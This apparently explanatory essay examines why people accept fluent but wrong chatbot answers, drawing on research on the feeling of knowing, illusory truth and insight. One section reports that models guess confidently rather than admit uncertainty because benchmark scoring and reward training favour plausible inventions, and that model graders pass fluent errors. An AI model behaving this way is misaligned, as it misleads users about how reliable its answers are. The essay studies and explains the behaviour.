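# Fluent answers from language models: why they feel right and how to decide what to check

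## What overreliance on a fluent answer is

Overreliance on a language model means accepting its answer when the answer is wrong. A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. Their wrong answers can read as well as their right ones, so a reader who judges answers by how well they read or how right they feel will accept some wrong ones along with the right ones. Long before chatbots, psychologists knew that people make a version of this mistake when judging their own answers. The standard example is an arithmetic problem about a bat and a ball.

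Together the bat and the ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents almost at once. Put that back into the problem and it fails: a 10-cent ball makes the bat $1.10, and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, with the bat at $1.05. (If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10.)

The sum is the first of three problems in a short test that Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third of them got none of the three right. Even people who answered 5 cents to the bat and ball problem had often thought of 10 cents first. Frederick found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents in the margins, but never the reverse. He also asked people to guess what percentage of others would solve the problem. Those who answered 10 cents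 thought it was easier, guessing 92%, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Both guesses were far too high.

People seem to get the bat-and-ball problem wrong because 10 cents is a tempting answer, not because the arithmetic is hard. Frederick's respondents did much better on a problem that takes more calculation, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in the forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, point out that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right size for the answer.

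The answer, 10 cents, comes with a feeling that it is right. Checking it means putting the number back into the problem, which takes a few seconds and gives a result that doesn't depend on the feeling. A step counts as a check only if it can show that the answer is wrong. Rereading "10 cents" slowly can't do that. Adding a 10-cent ball to a $1.00 bat is a poor check because the total is $1.10, as it should be, even though the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball instead of $1.00 more. A 10-cent ball can satisfy either of the problem's two conditions alone, but not both, so a good check tests both.

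The feeling can also persist after a correction. The blog post *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, a second-hand account of later experiments with the same problem, reports that most people who gave the intuitive answer were completely sure of it, and that some kept it after the experimenters told them it was wrong.

### Why a model's wrong answers read smoothly

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third, from MIT in 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, which was 2001, and none had searched the web. Each answer looked like a correct one, with a believable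 title and a real university. A reader who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong, but readers normally see only one answer.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Spelling, grammar and a polite tone recur throughout that text, so the model learns them well. Birthdays and dissertation titles follow no pattern, so the model has little to go on when one appeared only once or never. It can still write a fluent sentence around a wrong date. Capital cities give it little trouble because they appear often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every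 sentence in that text is true.

Their proof works by turning writing into sorting. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ,

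where δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. With birthdays, the sorting goes badly for anyone the model has not read about, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the subtracted terms stay small and the bound bites. With spelling, the sorting goes almost perfectly and the bound has next to nothing to say. The theorem covers pretrained models only. Developers then train them further, and Kalai and colleagues agree that this later training, along with tools such as web search, cuts errors a good deal.

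Models often guess instead of saying "I don't know", partly because of how developers score them. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If the model has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing scores better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Newer models have since overtaken both of these small models, but this kind of scoring still favors guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training with rewards can also encourage guessing, because a plausible invention often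 gets a higher reward than an honest "I'm uncertain", and that language models acting as graders often pass errors that read fluently.

Someone who wrote a precise, well-organised and correctly spelled reply to a technical question had usually studied the subject or at least taken trouble over the reply. People can bluff, so good prose never proved that an answer was right, but it gave the reader some reason to trust it. A language model writes with the same polish whether or not it has the fact. According to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, users can end up mistaking stylistic polish for reliability. This is understandable, because the habit served them reasonably well with human writers.

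### Accepting and rejecting answers

A reader can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Justified acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Justified rejection |

Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, which makes it different from trust. Someone who distrusts chatbots has still overrelied if they paste in a wrong answer to save time. Even complete trust doesn't result in overreliance if the person happens to look the answer up, finds the mistake and drops it. Their examples of overreliance include a programmer who accepts code with a security hole, and lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that did not exist. The opposite failure is underreliance, which automation researchers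 also call disuse. It is harder to notice because a person who rejects a correct answer seldom finds out that it was correct.

Ibrahim and colleagues also use "overreliance" in a wider sense, to mean giving a model tasks that it should not have at all. The narrow sense in the table has the advantage that researchers can count cases of it if they know which answers were right. A long answer may mix true and false statements, such as a page of advice with nine true statements and one false one, so researchers need to apply the table to each statement separately.

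Counting only overreliance or only underreliance is misleading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A reader who accepts every answer overrelies 10 times and never underrelies, while one who rejects every answer underrelies 90 times and never overrelies, and neither has judged any individual answer. If a training course or warning label halves overreliance, it may have made people better judges or just suspicious of everything. The only way to tell is to check whether they also reject more of the right answers.

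### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence in answers can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Someone who is 75% sure of each answer in a batch is well calibrated if 75% of them are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Discrimination, which many psychologists call sensitivity or resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The simplest measure, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* describes, is average confidence on the right answers minus average confidence on the wrong ones.

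Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same ten answers from a model, six of which are right. Ana is 60% sure of every answer. Her calibration is perfect because 60% of the answers are right, but her discrimination is zero because she is equally sure of the right and wrong ones. Ben is 90% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one, figures taken from an invented case in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014). He separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but his calibration is poor because his confidence averages 86% when only 60% of the answers are right.

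If Ana and Ben each have time for four checks, Ben checks the four answers he is least sure of and finds all four errors. Ana has no basis for choosing, so she picks four at random and finds 1.6 errors on average. Discrimination helps them choose which answers to check, but calibration matters when they decide whether to check at all. If Ben's rule is to look up anything he is less than 75% sure of, he looks up nothing and accepts four wrong answers, even though he ranked his answers perfectly.

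A model can also give a confidence figure for its own answer, and the same two measures apply to it. Servajean and Servajean (2026) note in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that the user will misread the figure if it is badly calibrated, and learns nothing from it if it does not discriminate at all. The reader's confidence is still separate from the model's, and a reader can be very sure of an answer in which the model has little confidence.

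### Monitoring, control and the choice of what to check

Confidence is useful only if someone acts on it. Psychologists call judging one's own thinking *monitoring*, and acting on that judgement, by stopping, carrying on or looking something up, *control*. Ackerman writes in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* that "monitoring drives control". In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) compare the pair to a thermostat, which registers the temperature in the background and switches the furnace on or off. They also describe a visitor to Paris who has memorised the name of the Metro station where she must change trains. On the way she notices two stations with similar names and begins to doubt her memory, which is monitoring. She then checks with another passenger, which is control.

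Seen this way, most people who answer 10 cents could have found 5 cents, but they didn't take a second look. Ackerman and Thompson offer several possible reasons. The feeling of rightness may be so strong that a second look seems pointless. It may be fairly weak but still good enough for the person's purposes. Or the person may not care enough about being right to take the time. Any of these could also lead someone to accept a chatbot's wrong answer, but only the first involves being badly misled by a feeling. Not caring enough can be sensible if the question was idle and a mistake would do no harm.

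Unlike the person who says 10 cents, who has at least worked on the problem briefly, the reader of a model's answer may have done no work on the question. That reader then has little basis for judging the answer except the text and what they already knew. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise in a subject may be especially influenced by surface features of a response, such as its length or lack of expressed doubt.

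Nobody has time to check every answer. Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes a few seconds, but confirming the title of a dissertation means finding the dissertation, or at least a catalogue that lists it, and tracing a medical claim back to good evidence can take an afternoon. Someone who asks a chatbot thirty questions a day could easily spend longer checking all the answers properly than they would have spent working without it. So people check some answers and accept the rest, often looking up what seems doubtful and trusting what seems right. This works about as well as their sense of doubt separates wrong answers from right ones. Because most answers will go unchecked, readers need to know which ones deserve a check and how far their own sense of certainty can help them choose.

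## Where the feeling that an answer is right comes from

People can often tell that they know something before they can recall it. Someone who can't name the tiny state between France and Spain may still feel sure they could pick it out of a list. Psychologists call this sense the *feeling of knowing*, and they first wanted to find out whether people could trust it.

In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) tested whether people can tell that they know an answer they can't recall. He asked questions to groups of 22 and 16 people, and whenever someone couldn't recall an answer, he had them judge whether they knew it. He then gave them a multiple-choice test on the same questions. People did better on the questions where they had felt they knew the answer, so the feeling was informative even when they couldn't produce the answer. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found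 that people also searched their memories for longer before giving up when they felt they knew the answer, except on questions where they had already guessed wrongly.

Hart proposed that memory contains a monitor that detects whether an item is there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists files without opening them. In *Knowing and the feeling of knowing* (2005), he objects that this leaves unexplained how the monitor detects the item. Later experiments suggest that there is no such monitor, and that people infer what they know from clues that can mislead them.

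### Familiar questions and half-remembered answers

People can feel that they know an answer because the question is familiar. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 and repeated some of them many times. Before answering, people had less than a second to say whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. They mostly felt they knew the answers they did know. But Reder and Ritter also varied how often people saw the parts of a problem separately from how often they saw the whole problem, and found that the feeling depended on the parts. If the numbers were familiar, people tended to think they knew the answer, even when a different arithmetic sign made the problem one they had never solved.

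Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar result with pairs of words. People who had recently rated the first word of a pair for pleasantness felt more sure that they knew the second, but they didn't recall it any better. Having people generate the second word during study improved their recall but didn't change how sure they felt.

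Koriat's own account starts when people search their memory for the answer. They notice how much comes to mind and infer from the amount whether the rest is in memory too. He tested this on 30 students at the University of Haifa, who saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of naming colours, they reported as many letters as they could. They got a point for each right letter but nothing for the string if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason not to guess. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight options, and took that test.

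| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

These counts include wrong letters, which also raised the feeling. In 19 of Koriat's 20 comparisons between strings with the same number of right letters, students felt surer when they had reported more wrong ones. Yet they were usually less likely to recognise the string. On two trials, a student mistakenly reported the whole previous string, getting all four letters wrong. The average rating on those trials was 90.

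The feeling was still a decent guide overall, because 88.8% of the letters students reported were right. Koriat measured its accuracy with gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, and the average was 0.55. Roughly, when a student recognised one string but not another and had rated them differently, the recognised string had the higher rating about 78% of the time. Students could do this well without being able to tell right letters from wrong ones, as long as most of what came to mind was right.

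That condition fails for some questions. Many people think of Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia, and having an answer come to mind makes them feel that they know. Koriat (1993) describes two earlier studies in which people matched English pairs of opposites with pairs in unrelated languages. Surer choices were more likely to be right on items that most people got right, but more likely to be wrong on items that most people got wrong. Koriat (1995) found a similar pattern with general-knowledge questions. The more readily a question brought answers to mind, the more strongly people felt that they knew, even when those answers were wrong.

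The two explanations fit together. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) argue that the familiarity of the question comes first and determines whether people search their memories. What they find then matters only if the question seemed familiar enough to prompt a search.

### Why a first answer feels right

The feeling of knowing concerns an answer that someone hasn't yet produced. Once an answer comes to mind, such as 10 cents for the price of the ball, it brings a *feeling of rightness*. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011), in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition*, studied this feeling by having people answer every problem twice. People first gave whatever answer came to mind and rated how right it felt. Then they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked to decide whether to keep or change their answer. The researchers measured rethinking by how long people spent on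 the second attempt and whether they changed their answer.

Each of their four experiments used a different task. Sixty people judged conclusions from "if… then" statements, and 48 did a version with three terms. Another 128 worked on problems that gave the make-up of a group and a description of one member, which might suggest a different answer from the group's make-up. The last 64 judged syllogisms, in which a conclusion may or may not follow from two premises. In all four experiments, quicker answers felt more right, and the more right an answer felt, the less time people spent rethinking it and the less often they changed it. Psychologists call the ease with which an answer comes to mind *answer fluency*. It is one kind of processing fluency, which is how easily people read, understand or remember something.

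People did feel less sure and spend longer rethinking when the description and the numbers pointed to different answers. But overall, the feeling that an answer is right is often a poor guide to accuracy. In the review that compared the mind's monitoring to a thermostat, Ackerman and Thompson give the example of anagrams. People judge HIWEN easier to unscramble than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, although pronounceable anagrams are harder. In a separate chapter, the two researchers note that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be zero on difficult reasoning tasks.

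The link between speed and the feeling is also fairly weak. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, repeated the two-answer procedure with 40 students and 48 syllogisms. Answers that students took longer to start giving tended to feel less right, but the correlation averaged only −0.17. The feeling was a better predictor of what students did next. They tended to spend longer rethinking answers that felt less right, with a correlation of −0.44. Answers they later changed had an average rightness rating of 3.9 on the seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 for those they kept.

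Stewart and colleagues tested whether an answer feels right because it comes to mind quickly or because it is entered quickly. On half the trials they slowed the mouse so that clicking an answer took about three seconds longer. This made no difference to how right the answers felt (5.10 with the slow mouse, 5.12 with the normal one), which suggests that the feeling depends on how quickly the answer comes to mind. Rethinking also did little to improve accuracy. With the normal mouse, students got 62.7% of the syllogisms right when they rushed and 63.1% when they then took as long as they wanted. They had no new information the second time, so rethinking was more like rereading than checking.

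If the feeling of rightness stops people from rethinking an answer, artificially strengthening it should make them less willing to try again. Wang and Thompson (2019), in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, tested this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. After judging each syllogism, people said whether their chance of solving it correctly on another try was higher or lower than an arbitrary figure, which was 10% or 20% for half of the problems and 80% or 90% for the rest. They then rated how right their answer felt and said whether they wanted to try the problem again.

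High anchors raised the ratings slightly, from 81.6 to 83.8 out of 100 in one experiment and from 82.5 to 85.1 in another, with 64 people in each. They had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to redo a problem. Answering speed did predict this, and in the second experiment people wanted to redo 24% of the problems they had answered slowly and 16% of those they had answered quickly. Wang and Thompson conclude that the experience of ease affects whether people want to redo a problem, and that shifting the rating without changing the experience doesn't change behaviour.

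That conclusion needs some caution. The anchors moved the ratings by only two or three points, which may have been too little to change anyone's mind. People also never got their second attempt, so the experiment measured only what they intended to do. Wang and Thompson's harder syllogisms also raise a doubt about the effect of ease. People answered them more slowly and felt less sure about their answers, but in three of the four experiments they were no keener overall to redo them. Ease clearly goes along with feeling right and with leaving an answer alone, but it is still uncertain how far ease causes people to leave an answer alone.

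Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, compared the effects of how quickly people reached a first answer and how easy the problem was to read. Speed predicted the feeling of rightness, but a hard-to-read font did not change it. Making text easier to read therefore does not necessarily make a person's own conclusion feel more right.

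### Settling for less as time passes

When no answer comes quickly, people work through several possibilities and have to decide when one is good enough. A simple theory would be that they set a target level of confidence, say 80%, and keep going until they reach it. Hard problems would then take longer, but people would be about equally confident in all their answers.

In Ackerman's *diminishing criterion model*, the confidence people require before answering drops as time passes. In her experiments, people rated their confidence every few seconds while they worked, and again when they gave their final answer. Confidence tended to rise as they worked on a problem, but people who answered early usually did so only when they were very confident, and those who took longer settled for less. In a hypothetical example, someone might insist on being 85% sure after ten seconds but accept 50% after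 a minute. Ackerman and Thompson report that people sometimes gave answers they were only 20% sure of, even when they could have answered "I don't know".

A person who has struggled with a question for a long time may accept an answer that they would have rejected at the start. They often know that they are unsure, so this is a different problem from a misleading feeling of rightness. Asking people how confident they are would catch many of these answers, but not a wrong answer that came quickly and felt right. People may well also lower their standards after a long time trying to verify somebody else's answer, but Ackerman's experiments were about people solving problems themselves.

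### Judging an answer that someone else supplied

The same caution applies to most of the evidence so far, because someone who reads a chatbot's reply hasn't searched their memory for the answer or come up with it themselves. The letters that Koriat's students recalled and the speed of a first answer therefore have no exact counterpart. Other experiments come closer because they had people judge answers or statements that the experimenter supplied.

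Ackerman and Thompson describe work in which Topolinski and Reber showed people an anagram, equation or word puzzle, then a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. People said "correct" more often when the solution appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was right. In an experiment by Bernstein, people read trivia questions with answers, such as "What is the fastest animal?" and "cheetah". They were more likely to accept the answer as true if the word "cheetah" had flashed up for a fifth of a second beforehand.

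Repetition has a similar effect over much longer periods. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty came up every time and the rest were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that people read a familiar statement more easily and take the ease as a sign of truth.

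*The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of how repetition affects whether people think a statement is true. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). This is a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions, enough to change someone's judgement when they have little other information, but people still reject many repeated statements.

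Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied only how easy statements were to see. People judged whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true, reading them on a white background in colours that stood out either well or poorly. They called the poorly visible statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the highly visible ones true slightly more often. A difference between tasks may explain why visibility mattered here, while a difficult font doesn't affect the feeling of rightness in reasoning problems. Someone solving a problem can go on the experience of finding an answer, but someone judging an obscure claim may have only its appearance to go on.

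Knowing the subject is only a partial defence. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, made it seem truer even to people who showed on a separate test that they knew the right answer (a kilt). People often seem not to consult what they know if a sentence reads easily enough. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) got people to use their knowledge by having them judge the accuracy of each statement when they first saw it. Repetition then no longer made the statements more believable to people who had the relevant knowledge, but judging accuracy early didn't help those who lacked it.

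That fits the account of Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015), who suggest that people first search their memories for something that bears on a claim and rely on feelings if they find nothing useful. In their experiments, people judged trivia claims, some of which came with a related photo that didn't show whether the claim was true, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts beside a claim about macadamia nuts. The photos made claims seem truer when each person saw some claims with photos and some without. The effect disappeared when one group saw photos with every claim and another group saw none.

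This last result matters for chatbots because almost everything they write is easy to read. If people notice ease mainly by contrast, it may add little to their belief in answers that are all easy to read, but they would still have one less way to tell those answers apart. Both points are inferences from experiments on single trivia claims. A chatbot's reply is usually longer, and other features, such as its tone, may also affect belief.

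### When ease is a good guide

Judging a statement by how easy it is to accept is often sensible. People remember things better when they have come across them many times rather than once, and true statements about ordinary matters tend to come up more often than any particular false one. The ease with which someone accepts "Paris is the capital of France" is therefore a decent summary of their past experience, and relying on it takes almost no effort.

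The ease of reading an answer helps a person judge whether it is right only if right answers feel easier than wrong ones in the situation at hand. Suppose that 80% of the answers a person reads are right, and that 90% of the right answers read smoothly but only 40% of the wrong ones do. Out of 100 answers, 72 are right and smooth, and 8 are wrong and smooth, so a smooth answer has a 90% chance of being right, compared with 80% for answers overall. If 90% of the wrong answers read smoothly too, there are 18 smooth wrong answers, and a smooth answer has an 80% chance of being right, the same as any other answer.

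In the second case, the person's sense of ease works as before, but it no longer helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the answers they accept are still right, so they may not notice the change. The 80% is the source's accuracy, which is 100% minus its base rate of error.

People can learn to interpret ease of reading differently. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the easily read ones were mostly false, and they then tended to call easily read new statements false. This suggests that people learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth, and can revise that habit if they find out often enough which statements were wrong. Someone who never looks up a chatbot's answers gets very little of that feedback.

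### Whether looking things up makes people feel they know more

People can also misjudge where their knowledge ends and an outside source begins. In *Searching for Explanations*, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to look up online how everyday things work, such as a zipper, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as the weather, without outside help. Those who had searched rated themselves about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The difference remained when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, and when the search turned up nothing useful.

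Eliseev and Marsh (2023) repeated the comparison in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations again rated their own ability higher than people who only read them, and pictures and other extras on the web pages didn't account for the difference. In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, Ward (2021) reported a related effect across eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions predicted higher scores on a later test without it than those who hadn't. Ward argues that a search often returns an answer before people have time to notice that they don't know it.

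Having the internet within reach can also make people less sure of what they know. Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015), in *Answers at your fingertips*, asked people general-knowledge questions and let some of them look up any answer they said they didn't know. Those people felt that they knew less and offered fewer answers of their own. The results are compatible because Ferguson and colleagues questioned people before they searched, and the other researchers asked for ratings afterwards.

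It isn't clear which of these findings applies to chatbots. Typing a question and getting an answer within seconds is a lot like searching. But chatbot users don't choose among pages or hunt for the relevant passage, which makes them more like the people who were handed an explanation, whose confidence rose less. If the effect does carry over, people who have just had several answers from a chatbot would overrate their ability to spot a mistake in the next one, which would make checking harder.

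## When a flash of insight is a guide to truth

Someone stuck on a problem may suddenly see the answer, with a rush of pleasure and a sense that it is obviously right. Psychologists call this "Aha!" moment an *insight experience*. The feeling of rightness that comes with a first answer, such as 10 cents for the ball, is often a poor guide to accuracy. It is a better guide when it comes with an insight, at least on the puzzles psychologists use to study insight.

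### How often insights are right

Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave people 15 or 16 seconds to solve each of a series of puzzles, such as finding the word that makes a compound with each of "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). As soon as people had an answer, they pressed a button, gave the answer, and reported whether it had come as an insight or they had worked it out step by step. *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, a university news release by Otto, reports that 94% of the insight answers to the word puzzles were right, compared with 78% of the worked-out ones. When people had to identify an object in a scrambled image, the figures were 78% and 42%.

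Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, found the same pattern in more than 400 people, but with much lower accuracy. On compound-word puzzles, insight answers were right 63% of the time and worked-out answers 38%. The figures were 63% and 34% on a second kind of word puzzle, and 38% and 19% on a third, which was the hardest. Insight answers to the hardest puzzles were twice as likely to be right as worked-out ones, but they were still wrong 62% of the time.

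Some of the gap probably comes from the time limit. In the word-puzzle experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 34% of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes were answers people had worked out step by step. The usual explanation, described in *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018), is that an insight arrives whole or not at all, so a person waiting for one runs out of time and gives no answer, while a person working step by step can guess from a partial solution. These experiments therefore don't show that insight is more accurate than careful reasoning by someone with plenty of time. One of the researchers, John Kounios, recommends analysis for problems with a known method, such as arithmetic.

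Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues worry in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth* that a link between insight and accuracy is more or less built into many of these puzzles, because researchers designed them so that solving them correctly would produce an insight. It is unknown whether the link holds for political, religious or scientific ideas.

In *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017), 70 students watched short films of a magician performing 37 tricks. They pressed a key when they had an idea of how a trick worked, rated from 0 to 100 whether they had felt an Aha, and then typed their explanation. Nobody told them whether they were right. The average Aha rating was 66.5 for right explanations and 52.3 for wrong ones, but the students rated 417 of their 1,124 wrong explanations above the average for right ones.

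There were only 654 right explanations. If about half of those scored above their own average, roughly 330 right explanations and 417 wrong ones had a rating that high. On that estimate, an explanation with a strong Aha was more likely to be right than one without, but still more likely to be wrong than right, because the students got most of the tricks wrong. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, also found that insights about magic tricks were right more often than other solutions. They suggest that wrong insights came partly from people knowing so little about how magicians work.

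People might also report an Aha only because they have already judged their answer to be good. Laukkonen (2018), in *The Phenomenology of Truth*, tried to avoid this problem by having about 60 people squeeze a grip-strength meter as hard as they could the moment an insight struck, before they had much time to reflect. Hard squeezes tended to accompany right answers on word puzzles and classic insight problems. On analytic problems, which people solve by reasoning strategically, neither the squeezes nor the reported Ahas had any detectable link with accuracy.

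In another of Laukkonen's experiments, 80 students named famous faces, popular songs and common smells. When they answered almost at once, they were right 91% of the time with or without an Aha. When they took longer, they were right 73% of the time with an Aha and 60% without one. The feeling helped predict accuracy only when they had been unsure for a while. The exception for analytic problems may not always hold, though. Wiley and Miller (2026) note in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* that some studies have also found a sizeable link between Ahas and accuracy on logic problems.

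### The Eureka heuristic and the insight fallacy

In *The Eureka Heuristic*, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen propose that people use the Aha as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, for judging their own ideas. On their account, people build up knowledge about a subject over time and combine it partly outside awareness, so when an answer appears, they can't retrace the steps that led to it. Instead they get a feeling, which is stronger the better the new idea fits what they already know, and they take a strong feeling as a sign of a good idea. Someone multiplying 46 by 83 doesn't need this signal because they can see each step, which would explain the results on analytic problems.

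Many insight puzzles, however, are hard because of what people already believe. In one, a window cleaner falls off a sixty-foot ladder onto concrete and is unhurt. Most people picture him at the top, but he was near the bottom. It seems odd that the Aha should signal agreement with existing beliefs if those beliefs got in the way. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that the Aha comes only after the solver has dropped the mistaken assumption. By then, the answer agrees with the rest of the story and with what the solver knows about ladders.

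If the feeling of insight measures how well an idea fits a person's knowledge, it can be no more reliable than that knowledge. A chess master's sudden idea for a move is more likely to be good than a beginner's because it draws on thousands of games. But a person can have learned a great deal that is false. Laukkonen and colleagues describe people who are, in a sense, experts in a conspiracy theory. When a new idea fits the theory, they have an Aha experience, which makes them surer of the theory.

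They call the resulting mistake the *insight fallacy*, which means concluding that an idea is true solely because it came with a flash of insight. They give the example of the mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia and believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Asked why, he said these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". It isn't a fallacy to think an idea is *probably* true because it came with a flash of insight, if your flashes of insight on that subject have usually been right.

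The difference between word puzzles and magic tricks fits this account. Most native speakers know the word "pineapple", and few students know how to make a coin vanish. But the two tasks differ in many other ways. Comparing magicians with other people on the same tricks would be a better test.

Wiley and Miller's experiment suggests that fit with knowledge is only part of the explanation. They gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them. Students wrote down the first move they thought of, worked for up to three minutes, and then rated their Aha from 1 to 5. The strongest Ahas came from students whose first move was already right. This conflicts with psychologists' traditional view that an Aha marks *restructuring*, a sudden change in how the solver sees the problem. On that view, the strongest Ahas should have come from students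 who started with a wrong move and then found the solution.

Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an Aha from several cues, including the pleasure of having an answer and how easily it came, much as they infer a feeling of knowing. Wiley and Miller accept that some students may have changed their view of the puzzle before writing anything down. If people do infer an Aha this way, anything that happens to produce pleasure or ease at the right moment could make an idea seem true.

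### Attaching the feeling to the wrong thing

In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tested whether an Aha about one thing can make people believe another. They recruited 300 people online and put a third of them in an anagram group. This group saw 26 claims, half of them false, with one word scrambled in each, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, and if they failed, the computer showed it to them. They rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and then said whether they had had an Aha. The other two groups rated the same claims without anagrams, and one of these groups had to wait 15 seconds for the missing word.

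People in the anagram group gave higher ratings when they reported an Aha (d = 0.629, a medium-sized effect). This result comes from the 69 people left in that group after exclusions, not from all 300. In the thesis that first reported the experiment, Laukkonen gives an average rating of 7.2 with an Aha and 6.3 without, among claims whose scrambled word people had solved. Across all three groups, true claims averaged 6.9 and false ones 5.9. So an Aha about the spelling of a word went with a 0.9-point difference in belief, nearly as large as the 1.0-point difference between true and false claims.

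It is less clear that the Aha caused the difference, because the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would have one. Someone who already believes that lithium is the lightest metal may unscramble "ithlium" more easily, enjoy it more, and rate the claim as true. Comparing the three groups avoids this problem, since people were assigned to them at random, but that comparison gave weak results. The groups didn't differ reliably overall. For the anagrams that most people could solve, the average rating was 7.0 in the anagram group and 6.5 and 6.6 in the other two.

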